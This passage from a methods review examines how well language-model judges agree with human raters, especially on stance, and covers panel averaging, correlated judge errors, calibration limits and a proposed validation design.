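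The most detailed study of this question concerns the quality of chatbot answers. The studies of stance are smaller and harder to compare.

### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among model judges, among people, and between the two groups on the same material. Three people and five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, graded 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages on three criteria. The first, task quality, was whether the answer did what the question required, which a grader can largely check. The other two were whether the language was acceptable and whether the answer contained made-up information. The researchers class both as subjective.

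The table shows the average correlation between the grades of two graders:

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Last figure as a share of the figure for two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Made-up information | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as well as the people did, but a judge and a person agreed much less than two people did. The judges therefore seem to share a standard that people don't apply, so their agreement with one another doesn't show that they could replace people. On task quality, most of the gap between judge-person and person-person agreement disappeared, although the judges, people and answers were the same.

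In a second collection, of medical advice in three of the languages, the judges picked the better of two answers. Their choices agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.445 but with people's choices at only 0.128. Individual cases suggest that this is because the judges favored medically complete answers, while people also considered whether a patient could afford the treatment and whether the answer was reassuring. But the published data don't identify the individual raters, so disagreement among the people may explain some of the gap.

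The gap also varied by language. In Telugu, judges agreed with people almost as well as with each other, but in Bengali the difference in correlation was 0.227. Only one of the criteria was checkable, so the contrast between checkable and subjective grading needs testing on more criteria.

Stance probably falls between the two. A reader can often settle which side a text takes by pointing to a sentence in it, but how strongly the text takes that side is more a matter of judgement.

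### Why an average of raters flatters the judge

Studies often compare a judge with the average of several people. An average contains less random error than a single rating, so a judge will correlate better with it. If the judge correlates with each single rater at r, and the raters correlate with one another at ρ, then its correlation with the average of m raters is

r × √(m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

On task quality, r is 0.418 and ρ is 0.474, so the judge's correlation with the average of three raters should be 0.519, which is exactly what Mukherjee and colleagues measured. The judge's grades are the same as before, and the correlation is higher only because an average of three raters is easier to match than a single rater. A researcher who compared 0.519 with the 0.474 between two people would wrongly report that the judge outperforms a human grader, because the person was compared with a single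 rater.

A matched comparison measures the judge and one human rater against the same target, the average of the other raters' scores. On task quality, the human rater's agreement with that average is about 0.55 and the judge's is 0.49. The figures are 0.43 and 0.25 on acceptable language, and 0.44 and 0.29 on made-up information. The judge is behind on all three criteria, by the same proportions as in the table.

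### Why larger panels didn't close the gap

Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the judges' grades. The next table shows how well panels of different sizes correlated with the average of two people, with their angles converted to correlations:

| Grader | Acceptable language | Made-up information | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Two judges | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
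| Five judges | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| One person | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

On task quality, two judges were enough to beat one person. On the subjective criteria, five judges still did worse than one person, even though comparing a panel with an individual favours the panel. By the formula above, an average of five people would reach about 0.62 on acceptable language and 0.63 on made-up information. Averaging removes the errors that differ between judges but keeps the standard they share. Since the judges agree with each other about as much as people do, averaging helps both groups equally, and the relative gap stays the same.

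The researchers estimate that no panel of these judges, however large, would match even one person on the subjective criteria. They assume that the benefit of each extra judge shrinks by a constant proportion. Their estimate is slightly more favorable for made-up information, where about eight judges would match one person.

Other studies express the same problem as a number of independent judges. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries as much evidence as

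k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes were in the same direction, with the judges choosing the label "contradiction" too often. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten judges at about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree.

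Judges from different companies can still vote alike. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that mixing model families doesn't make the votes independent when all the judges receive the same prompt. In Mukherjee and colleagues' medical data, the two most similar judges were GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model, which come from different companies. None of these panels scored stance, but if stance judges shared a tendency to label opposing texts as neutral, their votes wouldn't be independent either.

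### Why a few labels can't repair the judge

A researcher who finds such a gap may try to close it by rescaling the judge's scores to fit human ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues did this linearly for two judges they had trained on the medical answers. With fewer than about 40 labelled items, the 95% interval for the correlation between the rescaled scores and human ratings included zero, so the rescaled scores might have been useless.

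When the judge is weak and there are few labels, the fitted line can slope downwards, which reverses the order of the answers. If the true correlation is 0.13, about the average for judges trained in this way, a random sample of 40 items will give a negative slope about one time in five.

Larger labelled sets made the rescaling maps more reliable, but for one of the two judges, rescaling never improved on the original grades. Showing a judge human-rated examples in its prompt worked better, though the researchers tested this on only one model. Its correlation with human ratings rose to 0.184, which is still low but higher than the 0.123 for the much larger GPT-5.5.

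### Validation studies of stance

The figures for stance are generally higher. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, used three models to rate chatbots' answers on ten contested political topics, on a five-point scale from one side to the other. Three members of the research team then rated 200 of the answers. The models' median rating correlated with the team members' median rating at 0.85. The two medians were within one point for 95% of the answers and on the same side for 80.5%.

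This comparison uses a median on both sides, so it is more favourable than a comparison of one judge with one person. Individually, the three judges' scores correlated with the human median at 0.79 to 0.87. If we treat the median as an average, the formula gives an estimated correlation of about 0.75 between one judge and one person. Two people's scores correlated at 0.77, so these judges came much closer to the level of agreement between people than the judges of answers did on subjective criteria.

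All 200 answers came from models that researchers can download. The judges agreed less on answers from closed commercial models, at 0.44 to 0.62 compared with 0.70 to 0.79. They also placed those answers in the same category (for, neutral or against) only 40% to 58% of the time. The figure of 0.85 may therefore not hold for closed models.

Some results also depended on the choice of judge despite high agreement. The study tested whether loaded wording in a question shifts a chatbot's answer, and the average shift was in the expected direction whichever judge scored the answers. But the wording reversed a downloadable model's side in 7.8% of question pairs when one judge scored the answers and 20.5% when another did. A small difference in score is enough to move an answer near the midpoint to the other side.

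Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a lower correlation of 0.626 between the average rating of three judges and that of three volunteers, for 100 answers rated on a left-to-right political scale. They deliberately took the answers from the condition in which the judges agreed least, which made the test harder than a random sample would have.

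Whether 0.626 is a poor result depends on how closely the volunteers agreed with each other. If two volunteers' ratings correlated at 0.4, the average ratings of two separate groups of three would correlate at only 0.67, and the judges would be nearly as good as another group of people. If two volunteers' ratings correlated at 0.8, the group averages would correlate at 0.92, and the judges would be much worse than another group.

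In *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers labelled 500 texts written by chatbots, using five degrees of stance and a separate label for refusals. The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, had an F-score of 0.77. When the researchers merged "only pro" with "mostly pro" and "only con" with "mostly con", the F-score rose to 0.88. Most errors were therefore about how strong the stance was, and the judge almost never mistook support for opposition. The researchers chose this judge from 13 models and 8 prompts using the same 500 texts, so the figures are probably a little too high.

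Some validations are too small to show much. Jackson, Lapin and Thompson (2025), in *Gravity Well Echo Chamber Modeling With An LLM-Based Confirmation Bias Model*, used a judge to score how strongly Reddit comments support the comments they reply to, from −1 to 1. One person checked 40 of the scores, and their agreement with the judge was 0.57 by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With only one human rater, we can't tell whether the judge or the person was wrong when they disagreed.

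### How agreement rises without better scores

In Kucuk and colleagues' study of quotations about Bayesian models, two changes to the prompt made the scores more informative but lowered their reliability, the figure that a paper would normally report. With an early prompt, the three judges reached a reliability of 0.81 on held-out quotations, but they gave 99% of the quotations the exact midpoint of one of seven bands, which made it easy to agree. The final prompt made them use the scale more finely, and its reliability was 0.76. Earlier prompts had also named the most likely band and described how common each band was. Removing these hints reduced reliability by about 0.04.

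Clear-cut texts can have a similar effect. The same judges' intraclass correlation of 0.80 over all 6,858 quotations hid the much lower figure of 0.14 for the middle bands, and an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people rate 40 texts 0.1 and another 40 texts 0.9, and the judge scores all 80 correctly. People rate the remaining 20 texts between 0.3 and 0.7, but the judge gives those texts random scores from the same range:

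| Texts in the sample | Correlation over all texts | Correlation among moderate texts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 clear, 20 moderate | 0.97 | 0 |
| 20 clear, 80 moderate | 0.67 | 0 |

The judge is the same in both rows and can't distinguish between moderate texts in either. The clear texts dominate the correlation because they are furthest from the average. The choice of texts alone could therefore produce a gap like the one between 0.85 and 0.626 in the two studies of chatbot answers, although those studies also used different judges and scales.

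Researchers sometimes remove the hard cases. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) labeled stance with a model they had trained for the task, rather than a prompted judge. It reached an F-score of 0.93 only after they dropped every answer on which its confidence was below 0.9, about a third of the data, so the score applies to the clearer two thirds. If the dropped answers were mostly hedged, any estimate from the rest will also make opinion look more extreme than it was.

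### When people disagree

Most validations treat the average human rating as the correct score. This works well if raters see the same stance and differ only by small random errors. But if they understand the text in two different ways, as when only some take a comment as sarcastic, the average may describe a position that none of them saw.

A researcher who wants to know how the public will understand a text should therefore also measure the spread of ratings and test whether the judge predicts it. This takes many raters, because even when readers are evenly split over whether a text is supportive, three raters will all give the same answer a quarter of the time.

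An expert's reading is a better target when the stance depends on specialist knowledge. Kucuk and colleagues had one expert label the 251 quotations they used to develop and test their prompt, because they had no other experts trained in their coding rules. They acknowledge that this prevents them from estimating how well two experts would agree, and that similar training data may explain part of the agreement between their judges.

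Written rules can also define the target. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), two coders labelled 153 items of news coverage of a measles outbreak, for example as assigning blame or reassuring the reader. They disagreed on 67, with a kappa of only 0.48. A third analyst settled the disagreements by applying the coding rules consistently, and the model agreed with the resulting labels at 0.89. This shows that the model can follow those rules, but it doesn't show that ordinary readers would see the same thing in the news. The right target depends on what the researcher wants to measure. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) points out that measuring an abstract concept always involves choices about how to define it.

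Matching a person's performance is also weaker evidence that a judge is good when people disagree with each other. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 15. The researchers set each student aside in turn and compared both that student and the model with the other three. The model did at least as well as the student in 150 of 160 comparisons. This is a properly matched test on stance, but many of the comparisons may have been ties, and a single student was not a demanding standard because the students disagreed so often.

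Human agreement was higher in *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), where two people labelled stance in news about the war in Ukraine with a kappa of 0.77. Phi-4, the small model used as the judge, agreed less with each of them, with kappas of 0.62 and 0.58.

A judge can also agree with a person's ratings more closely than a second person does. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.36, a judge that always gave the average of all readers' ratings would correlate with one person's ratings at √0.36, or 0.60. A judge that reached 0.36 would match a human rater but could still improve a lot.

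Disagreement can help researchers find difficult texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 models with three trained coders and a group of crowd workers. Models and people agreed most on the texts where people agreed with each other, and the models' disagreements were concentrated in the same texts as the people's. The paper therefore proposes that people review the texts on which models disagree. This is an efficient way to find ambiguous texts, but it misses texts on which all the models make the same mistake.

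The human ratings may also be wrong, so a low correlation with them can understate a judge's accuracy. A researcher can test this by asking new people to rate the texts on which the judge and the original raters disagreed. But this can't reveal cases where the judge and the original raters agreed on a wrong rating. A balanced check would also include texts on which they agreed, without telling the new raters which texts were which.

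### What a convincing validation would contain

For one target proposition, a validation could use about 300 texts that were not used to develop the prompt. About half should have judge scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and the rest should cover both ends of the scale and any rare position that matters to the study. Some of the 300 should be drawn at random from the whole collection, because the judge may have scored moderate texts as extreme. If the researcher records each text's chance of selection, they can weight the results to estimate agreement across the whole collection.

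Five people should rate every text on the judge's scale without seeing the judge's scores. If two raters' ratings correlate at 0.56, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.79, and the average of five, 0.86. At the 9 pence per rating that Le Mens and Gallego paid, five ratings for each of 300 texts would cost £135, though trained raters would cost more.

The researcher would then leave out each human rater in turn and compare both that rater and the judge with the average of the other four. The report should give the agreement between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person, to show whether the judges share a standard that people don't.

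The report should also give separate results for moderate texts, for each side and for each topic. With 20 answers per topic, as in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' sample, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.94, which is too wide to identify a topic that the judge handles badly. With 100 texts, the interval is about 0.79 to 0.90. For each side, the report should include the average difference between the judge's scores and people's scores, because a constant error doesn't affect the correlation.
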